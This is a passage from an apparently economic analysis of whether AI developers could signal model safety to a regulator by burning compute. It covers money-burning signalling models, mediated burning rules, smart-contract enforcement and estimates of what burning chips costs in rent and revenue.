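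In one possible outcome with a bias of 0.1, developers below 0.2 say "low", those between 0.2 and 0.8 say "high", and neither group burns anything. Developers above 0.8 burn compute to reveal their exact level. A developer at 0.8 wants an estimate of 0.9. If it says "high", the estimate is 0.5 and it loses 0.16. If it reveals its level, it loses 0.01 before the burn. The burn must therefore start at 0.15 to make the developer indifferent between the two. It then rises with the level of safety at the same rate as before, reaching 0.19 at the top.

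Kartik found an error in the proof of the general claim. Moving the line between two grades changes the average safety on each side, and therefore the regulator's estimates, but Austen-Smith and Banks left this effect out of a key calculation. Their theorem holds under an additional regularity condition, which the example here satisfies. Kartik proves that even without that condition, a range of developers can reveal their exact level if the top grade is given up. In the example, developers below 0.3 would say "low" and everyone above would reveal their level. Full revelation remains an equilibrium with or without the condition.

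| Arrangement, with a bias of 0.1 | Average burn | Developer's average payoff | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | −0.093 | −0.083 |
| Two grades, words only | 0 | −0.041 | −0.031 |
| Two grades up to 0.8, exact levels above | 0.034 | −0.063 | −0.019 |
| One grade up to 0.3, exact levels above | 0.086 | −0.098 | −0.002 |
| Exact levels for all | 0.100 | −0.110 | 0 |

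From the second row down, each gain for the regulator costs the developer more than the regulator gains.

Kartik's best-known result in the note is that cheap talk can be influential with money burning only if it can be influential without it, leaving aside a borderline case. Following Austen-Smith and Banks, Kartik calls talk influential only if two types of sender burn the same amount, say different things and get different responses. The theorem therefore covers only what words can do among senders who burn the same amount, and burning could still inform a regulator whom words alone could not.

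A bias of 0.3 is above 1/4, so words alone cannot sort developers into even two grades. By Kartik's theorem, words will also make no difference among developers who burn the same amount. Yet if each developer burns 0.6 times its level of safety, the regulator learns every developer's exact level. The regulator's average payoff rises from −0.083 to 0, while the developer's falls from about −0.17 to −0.39. In the base case, safe developers burn 1 and unsafe ones burn 0, so the regulator also learns every developer's type, although no words are influential in Kartik's sense.

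Austen-Smith and Banks gave an example in which burning made words influential when they had not been before. Kartik shows that the example is not an equilibrium, because some senders would do better by imitating a slightly higher type.

How much a developer can burn also matters. Full revelation with a bias of 0.1 requires the safest developer to burn 0.2. Kartik shows that as the burning budget shrinks, only the least safe developers can reveal their exact type. Suppose a developer at 0.5 revealed its level. A developer at 0.4 wants exactly that estimate, and if it didn't imitate the first developer, it would get an estimate of at most 0.45, for a loss of at least 0.0025. If nobody can burn more than 0.002, imitation requires at most 0.002 of extra burning, which is too little to deter it. The same argument applies to every level from 0.1 upwards, so no developer in that range can reveal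 its exact level.

### The burning a developer would choose

These equilibria can coexist, and the theory does not predict which one a developer and a regulator will end up in. Economists often try to narrow the choice by asking which type of sender would gain most readily from an unexpected burn, then assuming that the receiver attributes the burn to that type. In a longer draft of his note, Kartik finds that the usual form of this test excludes little here. A stronger form excludes all the equilibria that rely on words alone, unless the burning budget is small, but he describes this form as quite strong for this model.

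Karamychev and Visser ask instead which equilibrium the sender would pick. They show that if the receiver's loss is the squared error, the sender never picks full revelation, whatever its own preferences within the model, because a little vagueness saves it more in burning than it loses from the less accurate estimate. For example, under full revelation with a bias of 0.1, developers between 0.6 and 0.8 burn between 0.12 and 0.16. If they all make the same claim instead, each burns 0.13 and the regulator estimates 0.7 for each of them. Developers at 0.6 and 0.8 are exactly as well off as before, so nobody outside the range has a reason to move in or to change its burn. Everyone between them gains, and a developer at 0.7 gains 0.01 because it gets the same estimate for a smaller burn.

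The same step benefits developers in any range of safety levels that they still reveal exactly. When every level of safety is equally likely and each side's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and what it wants, the developer's best equilibrium consists only of grades. Burning can only move the boundaries between grades or add another grade, and Karamychev and Visser find that even these changes don't help the developer when the bias is above 1/22 (about 0.045). A developer with a bias of 0.1 would therefore choose the two grades and burn nothing. In a laboratory experiment that Karamychev and Visser cite, senders also strongly preferred words to burning.

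With a smaller bias, voluntary burning can help both the developer and the regulator slightly. At a bias of 0.042, words alone support three grades, and the bias is just too large for a fourth. With burning, the developer's best equilibrium has four grades, and developers with safety levels between about 0.07 and 0.18 burn roughly 0.0055 to distinguish themselves from less safe ones. The developer's average payoff rises by less than 1%, from −0.0157 to −0.0156, and the regulator's rises by about 5%, from −0.0140 to −0.0132. The proof for transparent motives does not rule this out, because developers with different levels of safety want different estimates.

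Karamychev and Visser also describe a receiver for which full revelation is the sender's best choice. Suppose the regulator suffers an additional loss of more than 1 whenever it overestimates safety, however slightly. Their examples of such a penalty include a flood that tops a dyke and the harm to a decision maker's reputation when caught unprepared. This regulator responds to a vague claim by assuming the lowest level of safety consistent with it. Words alone then can't sort developers into grades, because those just below any dividing line would rather claim to be above it. With a bias of 0.1 and no burning, the regulator estimates every developer's safety at 0, and the average payoffs are −0.44 for the developer and −0.33 for the regulator. If developers burn according to the schedule for full revelation, the payoffs rise to −0.11 and 0.

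In this case the developer has good reason to burn compute voluntarily, because the regulator's caution leaves it so much worse off if it stays silent. But this depends on the developer wanting only a slightly inflated estimate. If every developer just wants approval, the regulator's caution does not help. A regulator that had to be 90% sure before approving would still refuse every developer that offered only words, and a developer that burned enough to convince it would still end with a payoff of 0.

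## When a third party enforces the burning

A developer could give a third party control of some of its compute before knowing whether its model is safe, with fixed rules for when to burn it. Liu and Yu prove that this usually raises the developer's average payoff if full commitment would benefit the developer. In the base case, a third party that can burn compute worth twice as much as approval raises the payoff from 0 to 0.27. As the amount of burnable compute grows, the payoff approaches 0.43.

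Economists call the third party a mediator. It does not test the model and needs no expertise in AI, because all it does is apply the rules. Events run in this order:

1. The developer fixes the rules and gives the mediator control of *C* units of compute, the burning budget. For each report that the developer might make, the rules say what message the mediator will send to the regulator and how much it will burn. They may tell it to draw lots.
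2. The developer learns whether its model is safe.
3. It reports "safe" or "unsafe" to the mediator in private. It can lie.
4. The mediator sends its message and burns compute as the rules require.
5. The regulator sees the message and the burn, but not the report, and approves or refuses.

The developer has committed to the consequences of each report, but not to reporting honestly. Liu and Yu argue that burning is useful only with this intermediate commitment, because voluntary burning cannot raise the developer's payoff and a fully committed developer would not need to burn anything.

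### Why payoffs have to match only on average

A developer that burns compute voluntarily chooses its own signal, so every signal in use must give it the same net payoff. With a mediator, the developer chooses only a report. The report determines which lottery over messages the developer enters, and it must accept whichever message it draws. One message can therefore be worth far less than another, as long as the two reports are worth the same on average. If reporting "safe" were worth more than reporting "unsafe", every developer would report "safe", since they all want the same thing.

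A mediator that cannot burn anything does not help in the base case. Both reports would have to lead to the same chance of approval, so only 30% of the approved models would be safe, and the regulator would do better to refuse them all. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2023) shows that, in general, when a mediator cannot burn, the sender's payoff must be uncorrelated with the receiver's belief. A regulator that approves only models it thinks are probably safe creates such a correlation. The mediator can cancel it by attaching the burn to the message that makes the regulator most confident.

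Liu and Yu find that the best rules rely on two kinds of message. With a persuasive message, the developer burns nothing and gets the best decision the regulator is willing to make given what it then believes. With a credibility-gaining message, the developer burns the whole budget and gets the decision it likes least among those the regulator is willing to make. No developer would choose to send a credibility-gaining message, but the rules include it to make one of the reports less tempting, so that the regulator can believe the persuasive messages. The rules may also include some messages that only even out the payoffs.

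### The best rules in the base case

The customer of Liu and Yu's salesman gains 5 from buying a good product, loses 5 from buying a bad one, and so buys only if the product is at least as likely to be good as bad. This is the base case with different names, and their formula for the salesman's payoff applies to the developer. With a budget of 2, the best rules are:

- If the developer reports "safe", the mediator tells the regulator that the model is certainly safe and burns 2 units with probability 4/11. Otherwise it issues a clearance and burns nothing.
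- If the developer reports "unsafe", the mediator issues the same clearance with probability 3/11. Otherwise it tells the regulator that the model is unsafe. It burns nothing in either case.

Safe models with a clearance make up 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.191 of all models, and unsafe models with a clearance make up 0.7 × 3/11 = 0.191. A model with a clearance therefore has a 1/2 probability of being safe, and the regulator approves it. The regulator also approves models the mediator has certified as safe.

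A developer that reports "safe" always wins approval but loses 2 units with probability 4/11, so its average payoff is 1 − 8/11 = 3/11, or 0.273. A developer that reports "unsafe" wins approval with probability 3/11 and never burns compute, so its average payoff is also 3/11 and neither developer has a reason to lie.

The same calculation works for any budget above 1. Let *r* be the probability that the mediator burns the budget after a "safe" report, and let *m* be the ratio of safe to unsafe models, here 3/7. Each safe model with a clearance provides cover for one unsafe model, so the mediator can clear a share *m*(1 − *r*) of the unsafe ones. The two reports are worth the same if

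1 − *rC* = *m*(1 − *r*), which gives *r* = (1 − *m*)/(*C* − *m*).

The developer's average payoff is then *m*(*C* − 1)/(*C* − *m*), which is Liu and Yu's formula in different letters.

With a budget of 1 or less, the payoff stays at 0. Suppose the mediator could burn only 0.8. Even if it burned that much after every "safe" report, the report would still be worth 0.2. An honest "unsafe" report would be worth 0 because no safe models would be left to provide cover, so every unsafe developer would report "safe".

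| Arrangement | "Safe" reports followed by a burn | Average burn per safe developer | Unsafe models approved | Developer's average payoff | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 1, all types revealed | 100% | 1 | none | 0 | 0.3 |
| Budget of 1.1 | 85% | 0.94 | 6% | 0.064 | 0.255 |
| Budget of 2 | 36% | 0.73 | 27% | 0.273 | 0.109 |
| Budget of 10 | 6% | 0.60 | 40% | 0.403 | 0.018 |
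| No limit (approached, never reached) | close to 0 | 0.57 | 43% | 0.429 | 0 |
| Full commitment | none | 0 | 43% | 0.6 | 0 |

Liu and Yu's formula covers only the developer's payoff, but the regulator's payoffs follow from the same rules by arithmetic. The regulator gains 1 from each model that the mediator certifies as safe and breaks even on the cleared ones, so its average payoff is 0.3*r*.

### Who burns and who benefits

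Only safe developers burn compute under these rules. Requiring a burn after an "unsafe" report would make honesty less attractive to the developers already tempted to lie. Attaching a burn to the clearance wouldn't help either, because unsafe developers that were cleared would also have to burn compute.

The burned compute is also worth more than the approval that comes with it. With a budget of 2, a safe developer that draws the burn ends up with a payoff of −1, and would have done better not to apply. No developer would burn the compute voluntarily at that point, so the mediator needs control of it in advance. If approval were worth $1 billion, the mediator would have to be able to destroy $2 billion worth of compute, and would do so to four in eleven safe developers.

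The developer's gain comes from unsafe approvals. Unsafe developers burn nothing, so their average payoff equals their chance of approval, and every type gets the same average payoff. With a budget of 2, an unsafe developer's chance of approval and every type's average payoff are both 27%. In the base case, no rules the mediator could use would give developers a gain without unsafe approvals, because an unsafe developer gets at most its chance of approval and a safe developer cannot get more than an unsafe one.

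The regulator's average payoff under these rules is 0.3 minus 0.7 times the developer's average payoff. If the developer writes the rules, the regulator therefore wants the budget to be as close to 1 as possible. A budget of 10 leaves the regulator with almost nothing, because the mediator seldom has to use it, even though it sounds like a stronger demonstration of good faith than a budget of 1.1.

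The regulator also benefits from seeing the burn. If the mediator could burn in secret, it could clear every safe developer and burn 4/7 of a unit from each. Safe developers would end up with 3/7, and the mediator could clear three in seven unsafe models, giving their developers the same average payoff. The developer would then get 0.429 with a budget of only 0.57, and the regulator would get 0. When the regulator can see the burn, it learns which models are certainly safe, so the mediator can no longer use those models to get unsafe ones cleared. Liu and Yu assume a visible burn for a different reason, which is that it requires less commitment from the sender and suits a mediator that is a public algorithm.

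### Large budgets and the remaining gap

Liu and Yu's recipe for turning any disclosure rule into one that a mediator can run explains why the payoff stops at 0.429 instead of reaching 0.6. The mediator follows the original rule most of the time but reveals the sender's type with a small probability *δ*. If a type does better than the others under the original rule, the mediator burns enough when it reveals that type to bring its average payoff down to the lowest of any type.

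The developer's best rule under full commitment clears every safe model and three in seven unsafe ones. Applying the recipe to this rule with *δ* at 1% gives unsafe developers a payoff of 0.99 × 3/7 = 0.424. Safe developers always get approved, so the mediator has to take 0.576 from each of them on average. Since it burns in only one case in a hundred, each burn has to be 57.6 units. As *δ* approaches zero, the burn grows without limit and the developer's payoff approaches 3/7.

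The recipe can only lower the better-treated type's payoff. So however large the budget, the developer gets at most the highest payoff that any disclosure rule can guarantee its worst-treated type. Liu and Yu point out that a sender with full commitment would get the same payoff if it were so cautious that it judged every rule by the type that does worst. In the base case, full commitment is worth 1 to a safe developer and 3/7 to an unsafe one, or 0.6 on average. The mediator has to burn the difference of 4/7 for the 30% of developers that are safe, which accounts for the missing 0.171.

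This gap can be much larger when mistaken approvals do more harm. If the regulator loses 9 from an unsafe approval, it has to be 90% sure that a model is safe before approving it. It will then tolerate only one unsafe model for every nine safe ones, so at most 1 in 21 unsafe models can get clearance. Full commitment would be worth 0.333 to the developer, but even a mediator with an unlimited budget could give it no more than 0.048.

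Developers may also lack budgets this large. Liu and Yu describe the budget as a stand-in for limited liability or limited credit, and no developer could put up compute worth 57.6 times the value of an approval unless approvals were worth little to it. The calculation also assumes that the developer cares only about its average payoff. A company that a single burn could bankrupt would prefer a certain loss to a 1% chance of losing everything, even if the average loss were the same, and might refuse to take part.

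### When the result holds

Liu and Yu's main theorem rests on the following conditions:

- Motives are transparent.
- The budget is larger than the difference between the sender's best and worst decisions, which is 1 in the base case.
- Take any belief and any decision that is optimal for the receiver at that belief. Then some belief that treats the same types as possible makes that decision the only optimal one. Receivers that violate this are exceptional, in the sense that a randomly chosen set of payoffs would violate it with probability zero.

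Under these conditions, a larger budget strictly raises the sender's payoff, unless the mediator is useless to begin with. In that case, the sender gets the same payoff from cheap talk, a mediator that cannot burn, and a mediator that can. With only two types, the theorem holds without the condition on the budget.

Liu and Yu rule out the useless case by adding two conditions. Full commitment must be worth more than cheap talk, and small changes in the prior must not change the cheap-talk payoff. The second condition holds for almost every prior. The base case meets all of these conditions, since full commitment is worth 0.6, cheap talk is worth 0, and cheap talk would still be worth 0 if the prior were 0.29 or 0.31.

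"Almost every" leaves exceptions. One of Liu and Yu's examples fits a regulator that can refuse a model, allow a limited release or allow a full release, which are worth 0, 1/4 and 1 to the developer. The regulator allows a limited release if the probability that the model is safe is at least 1/5, and a full release if it is at least 2/3. At a prior of exactly 1/5, the developer gets 1/4 without saying anything, and no amount of burning can raise this, although full commitment would raise it to 0.3. At a prior of 0.21, the developer also gets 1/4 without burning, but an unlimited budget would raise this to about 0.257. Burning therefore fails only at a prior of exactly 1/5, but the gain is tiny at priors near it.

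The condition on the receiver matters too. In an example that violates it, a mediator that cannot burn gives the sender a payoff of 7/3, more than cheap talk does, and burning adds nothing.

Burning never completely closes the gap to full commitment. Liu and Yu prove that if a mediator with an unlimited budget could give the sender as much as full commitment does, cheap talk could too. Their proof uses a related result by Corrao and Dai that a mediator without burning reaches the full-commitment payoff only if cheap talk already does.

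### If safe and unsafe developers want different things

Transparent motives is the condition that AI developers are least likely to meet. Liu and Yu use an example to show what can go wrong without it. A buyer values a product at either 1 or 2 and wants to persuade the seller to charge 1. More than half of buyers value it at 2, so without further information the seller charges 2. Buyers who value it at 1 would have to set themselves apart to get the lower price, but they gain nothing from it because a price of 1 leaves them no surplus, while the other buyers would save 1. No mediator can help here, even one that burns money in secret.

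A similar problem arises if an unsafe developer gains more from approval than a safe one. As before, let approval be worth Vs to a safe developer and Vu to an unsafe one, and let a unit of compute cost them cs and cu. Suppose that reporting "safe" instead of "unsafe" raises the chance of approval by *A* and the average burn by *B*. Safe developers report honestly if *B* is at most *A* × Vs/cs, and unsafe developers do so if *B* is at least *A* × Vu/cu. Both are possible only if

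Vu/cu ≤ Vs/cs,

which is the same condition as for voluntary burning. If approval is worth 1.2 to an unsafe developer and 1 to a safe one, reporting "safe" can never raise the chance of approval, and the regulator will refuse every model. The same is true if unsafe developers value approval at 0.7 but have spare chips that cost them only half as much to give up. A mediator therefore does nothing to answer the deep-pockets objection.

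When the condition holds by a wide margin, a mediator helps the developer considerably. If incidents reduce the value of approval to 0.7 for unsafe developers and compute costs everyone the same, a voluntary burn of 0.7 gives the developer 0.09 on average and the regulator 0.3. A mediator using similar rules with a budget of 2 would give the developer about 0.32 but the regulator only about 0.07.

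The base case is on the boundary, where both types are indifferent between the two reports. No rules can make both types prefer honesty, because whatever makes a report more attractive to one type makes it more attractive to the other. If even a few unsafe developers reported "safe" under the rules above, the posterior after a clearance would fall below 1/2 and the regulator would refuse. Rules for real developers would need some margin.

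Differences in motives can also make the mediator unnecessary. Koessler and colleagues study "intimidation games", in which a strong sender welcomes a challenge that a weak one fears. One of their examples is a lawsuit. Suppose a settlement is worth 1 to any plaintiff, while a trial is worth 1.5 to a plaintiff with a strong case and −1 to one with a weak case. If the defendant goes to trial half the time, suing is worth 1.25 on average to the strong plaintiff and 0 to the weak one. Enough weak plaintiffs then stay away that the defendant is willing to settle half the time with those who sue. The risk of a trial deters weak plaintiffs without any burning. It also hurts the weak plaintiffs who do sue, whereas burning hurts safe developers. A developer with a safe model might similarly welcome an investigation that would bring it good publicity.

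### Who could enforce the rules

The company that runs the data centre is an obvious candidate to enforce the burning. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that compute providers should act as intermediaries for AI regulation by securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. A provider that can cut off a developer for breaking the law could also hold part of the developer's prepaid capacity in reserve and cancel it when the rules require it. The provider would also need authority over the developer's own data centres, or the developer could replace the lost compute there.

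A provider has its own interests, though. It wants to keep the developer, a large customer, and may own shares in it. If the provider can resell the cancelled capacity, it makes money from every burn and could secretly share the proceeds with the developer. The developer would then lose less than the regulator thinks.

Liu and Yu consider a different kind of mediator, a smart contract. This is a program that runs automatically once its conditions are met, on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. In their example, financial companies feed risk information into a smart contract, which uses a public algorithm to produce an assessment for customers. The burned money could be the fees for running the contract, or tokens that the company has to transfer to its customers.

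Kimon Drakopoulos, Irene Lo and Justin Mulvany proposed a blockchain mediator before Liu and Yu did. According to the abstract of a talk at NUS Business School (2024), they find that a mediator that charges the sender different prices for different messages can succeed where a free one fails. The sender pays the mediator, so the money is not destroyed. This doesn't change the sender's incentives, but it could greatly change the mediator's. Liu and Yu add a general account of how much the sender can gain and when a larger budget helps.

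Smart contracts suit the task because they can force a party to do something it will later regret. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) shows that a contract can commit a player to act irrationally in particular situations, which makes otherwise empty threats credible. Giving up 2 units of compute for an approval worth 1 is irrational in this sense. *Mechanism Design with Blockchain Enforcement* (Matsushima and Noda, 2020) uses smart contracts to enforce agreements without a court or any other trusted third party. But a smart contract can destroy only what is on its ledger. It could hold and then delete tokens that entitle the developer to computing time, but someone would still have to make sure that the data centre turned away a developer without tokens.

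### Keeping the report secret and the draw final

The regulator must not see the developer's report. If it did, it would refuse every model reported as unsafe, whatever the mediator's message. Developers would then gain nothing by reporting "unsafe", so they would all report "safe". A smart contract that published its inputs would cause this problem by revealing the report to the regulator.

*A Smart-Contract to Resolve Multiple Equilibrium in an Intermediated Repo Trade* (Aronoff and Townsend, 2025) addresses a similar problem, in which two broker-dealers report their clients' trading intentions to a contract. The design uses special hardware and cryptography to keep the reports confidential. Auditors can still check the contract's calculations with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. A regulator would want the same kind of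 check on a mediator that draws lots in private.

The developer must also be unable to avoid the result of the draw. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, Azar (2026) points out that a sender who sees the message before the receiver does can suppress unfavourable ones, even if every message it releases is verifiably correct. He proposes giving the receiver the message and a certificate without letting the sender learn which message came up. He proves that this is as demanding as secure two-party computation, in which two parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

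The rules for a budget of 2 would fail if developers could suppress draws. If a safe developer that drew the burn could withdraw its application and keep its compute, reporting "safe" would be worth 7/11, or 0.64, instead of 0.27, and every unsafe developer would report "safe". If unsafe developers could reapply after a refusal, 47% of them would be cleared within two tries instead of 27%. Only 37% of the cleared models would then be safe, and the regulator would refuse them. A mediator would therefore need to take custody of the compute before the draw and recognise a refused model if its developer resubmitted it under another name.

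A mediator might also give in to pressure. In Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin's *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a political leader communicates with a firm through a central bank. With some probability the bank issues its official report, and otherwise it issues whatever message the leader wants. The firm cannot tell which it received. Suppose a developer could similarly get a clearance on demand from the mediator 10% of the time. Under the rules for a budget of 2, the posterior after a clearance would fall to 0.45, and a regulator that knew about the influence would refuse.

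If everyone knows the 10% chance of influence beforehand, the rules can allow for it. The mediator, when free of influence, would clear 19% of unsafe models instead of 27% and burn compute after 40% of "safe" reports instead of 36%. Average payoffs would stay the same because the improper clearances would replace some of those the rules used to grant. This works only until the chance of influence reaches 27%, when improper clearances alone would account for as many unsafe models as the original rules cleared. A regulator that underestimated the influence would keep approving clearances and lose on average by doing so.

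### Would a regulator agree?

In Liu and Yu's model, the developer writes the rules and the regulator can only respond to the messages. A real regulator could insist on its own rules. With a budget of 2, it could have the mediator reveal every report and burn the whole budget after half of the "safe" ones. Safe developers would then lose 1 unit on average, which is the full value of approval, so unsafe developers would have no reason to lie. The regulator would get 0.3 and the developer 0, the same as with a voluntary burn of 1.

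Developers that gain nothing have no reason to take part, so the regulator may prefer to leave them something. For example, it could allow a budget of 1.1 and accept that 6% of unsafe models will get through. It could also announce a stricter standard and approve only models that are at least 75% likely to be safe. With a budget of 2, 1 in 13 unsafe models would then get through under the developer's best rules. The developer would get 0.077 and the regulator 0.246, about the same as with a budget of 1.125 and the ordinary standard. The regulator would have to keep to the stricter standard even when it would gain by approving a model that fell short, such as one that was 60% likely to be safe.

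The political and legal difficulties may be worse. Under the developer's preferred rules with a budget of 2, three in eleven developers that tell the mediator their model is unsafe receive a clearance anyway. The mediator would be helping a developer win approval for a model it had been told was unsafe. A cloud provider in that role could face lawsuits or prosecution if the model did harm, and a public body could hardly agree to keep the developer's admission secret. Developers would also worry that a court might later force the mediator to hand over their reports. The formal model's payoffs don't include this risk, which would lead more developers with unsafe models to report "safe".

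A regulator could forbid the mediator from clearing any model that its developer reported as unsafe. In the base case, this would remove the developer's entire gain, because an honest developer with an unsafe model would get nothing, and a developer with a safe model cannot get more than that.

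## What a developer gives up when it burns compute

In the models, a burn of 0.7 is a loss of 0.7 by definition. A regulator sees only chips and hours, and has to work out what they were worth to the developer. Three acts destroy compute, and a fourth looks similar but only transfers it:

| What the developer does | What it loses | For how long | Can it undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs useless calculations | The use of the chips, and the electricity | Until it stops | It can stop at any time but cannot recover the hours |
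| Leaves chips idle | The use of the chips, less the electricity it saves | Until it restarts them | It can restart at any time but cannot recover the hours |
| Destroys chips | All their future use | The rest of their working life | No, but it may be able to buy replacements |
| Gives capacity to others | The use of the chips | The agreed term | It gets the chips back but not the hours |

Running useless calculations costs a developer little more than leaving its chips idle. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, 100,000 chips use about $7 million of electricity in 30 days, while renting that many chips for a month would cost over $200 million. The calculations must be worthless to the developer. Mining a cryptocurrency would earn back part of the loss. Miners on the Pearl blockchain multiply matrices, and the same work could help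 run an AI model.

A developer that destroys a chip gives up all of the chip's future earnings at once. For a chip that could have earned $3 an hour for two more years, that is about $53,000 before running costs. At that rate, destroying 4,100 chips costs as much as idling 100,000 for a month. If replacements are easy to buy, the developer loses only the price of the new chips and the use of the old ones until the new ones arrive. Destruction does have the advantage of being complete immediately. A developer that promises to idle its chips for 30 days can restart them on the second day, so a regulator that wants to see the whole burn has to wait a month.

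A developer that lends its chips to a university loses as much as if it had left them idle, but the university gains. This is an argument for donations as a policy, though the recipient might secretly give the developer something in return.

### Why the number of operations is a poor measure

The developer's main loss is an opportunity cost, the value of the best use it would otherwise have made of the chips. The number of operations performed does not measure this loss. A developer loses nearly as much by leaving chips idle as by running useless calculations on them, even though idle chips perform no operations. If the chips would have stood idle anyway, running useless calculations on them costs the developer only the electricity.

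*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns of a similar gap in laws that apply only to models above a certain size. Spending and computation usually rise together, but a developer can deliberately lower one while raising the other, for instance by replacing expensive human-written data with machine-generated data that is cheap but takes a lot of computation. The paper therefore recommends separate thresholds for spending and computation. If a regulator asked developers to burn a set number of operations, they would choose the hardware that performs those operations at the lowest cost.

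Chip time also can't be saved for later, so the loss from burning an hour of it depends on what that particular hour was worth. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Anthropic counted usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' limits, to move demand to hours when it had more capacity. Suppose a chip-hour is worth $6 during those six hours and $2 during the other eighteen. The average is $3, but a developer that burned only off-peak hours would lose $2 per chip-hour, a third less. Developers that can fill the quiet hours with training runs have less room to reduce their losses this way.

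A developer could also burn compute cheaply at the end of a lease. In November 2026, Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. At the market rate he gives, $6.53 per chip per hour, 30 days' use of those chips would be worth $235 million. But a developer that no longer needed such chips and wasn't allowed to sublet them could idle them for the last month of the lease and lose almost nothing.

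### Pricing a burn

If the developer could use or rent out every hour, the cost of a burn is

number of chips × hours × value of a chip-hour.

At $3 an hour, 100,000 chips for 30 days cost 100,000 × 720 × $3 = $216 million. That price is close to the going rate for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Newer chips cost much more, as the rental prices for 28 November in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) show:

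| Chip | Rent per hour | 100,000 chips for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $212 million |
| H200 | $6.88 | $495 million |
| B200 | $9.52 | $685 million |
| B300 | $10.85 | $781 million |

A regulator also has to choose which price of compute to use. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The same burn would cost $197 million at the first price and $254 million at the second. Large customers negotiate their own prices. Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX covered about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese news report. That comes to about $5.30 per chip-hour.

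For a leading developer, $216 million is a modest sum. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue in August at over $40 billion and cites a report that Anthropic's had reached $65 billion by the end of July. A developer earning $50 billion a year takes in about $4.2 billion a month, so the burn would cost it about 5% of a month's revenue.

Whether that is enough depends on the value of approval. In the earlier case, incidents cut this value to 0.7 for unsafe developers, so the burn has to be worth between 70% and 100% of what approval is worth to a safe developer. A burn of $216 million separates safe developers from unsafe ones only if a safe developer values approval at between $216 million and $309 million. The upper figure is little more than two days' revenue for the developer in the example, and approval of its main new model would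 probably be worth far more.

If approval is worth $5 billion in profit, the smallest burn that works is $3.5 billion. At $3 per chip-hour, that means idling 100,000 chips for 16 months or 1.6 million chips for 30 days. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so the burn would exceed what it spends on them in a month. A mediator with a budget of twice the value of approval would need to control $10 billion worth of compute, about as much as Anthropic spends in a quarter.

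### When the rent is the wrong price

The rental price is a good estimate of the developer's loss only if the developer can freely rent chips from others or to them. If it cannot get more chips and has customers waiting, it also loses sales. Anthropic's annual revenue in mid-2026 was about 1.6 times its annual spending on compute. If compute were the only limit on sales, and every dollar spent on it brought in the average amount of revenue, burning $216 million of compute would reduce revenue by about $350 million. The true figure could be much lower, because a developer would drop its least profitable work first.

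Chips were scarce early in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that providers had no chips of any type left to rent on demand, and that the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March. Around the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply", and SpaceX cut its prices for small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some start-ups had committed to more servers than they could use. Burning that spare compute would cost them only the rent a subtenant would have paid. The surplus may be brief, since Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity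 to produce it.

Chip rents can also diverge from what a developer earns from the chips. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that rents rose during 2026 while the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, fell sharply. A developer that sells tokens and cannot sublet its chips may therefore lose less from an idle hour than the rent suggests.

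The same chips can be worth very different amounts to two companies. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its others and could not make it work for its own model, Grok. Leaving the site idle would have cost SpaceX little at first, but once Anthropic was willing to pay for it, SpaceX would have given up the rent.

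### Do careful developers lose more?

The deep-pockets objection was that an unsafe developer might lose less from each chip-hour than a safe one. A model in Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, offers a way to test this. Several developers race to build a new AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Its payoff is

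*σ* × *q* − (1 − *σ*) × *d* − *r* × *X*,

where *σ* is the probability that there is no disaster, *q* is the developer's chance of winning a prize of 1, *d* is what a disaster would cost it, *r* is the price of compute and *X* is the amount it buys. A developer with a high *d* is careful in the sense that it has more to lose from a disaster. That is not the same as having a safe model, but the two are likely to go together.

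The payoff formula used by Jensen and his co-authors implies a cost for each lost chip-hour, though they do not discuss it. A developer that burns *b* units of compute can replace them at price *r* each and carry on as before, so it loses exactly *r* × *b*, whatever its attitude to safety. If everyone can buy chips at the same price, careful and careless developers therefore lose the same amount when they burn the same compute, and the deep-pockets objection fails.

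If they cannot replace the chips, the result depends on how many they had. Let a developer's performance be the square root of the compute it spends on performance, and let its odds of avoiding a disaster be ten times the square root of the compute it spends on safety. Its rival has a fixed performance of 0.5 and never causes a disaster. Compute costs 0.1 per unit. A disaster costs a careful developer 1 and a careless one nothing except its chance of the prize. The careful developer then buys 1.76 units and the careless one 1.36. The table shows what each loses by burning half a unit:

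| Situation | Careful developer's loss | Careless developer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both can buy replacements | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| No replacements, but each had bought all it wanted | 0.061 | 0.064 |
| No replacements, and each had only 1.36 units | 0.088 | 0.064 |

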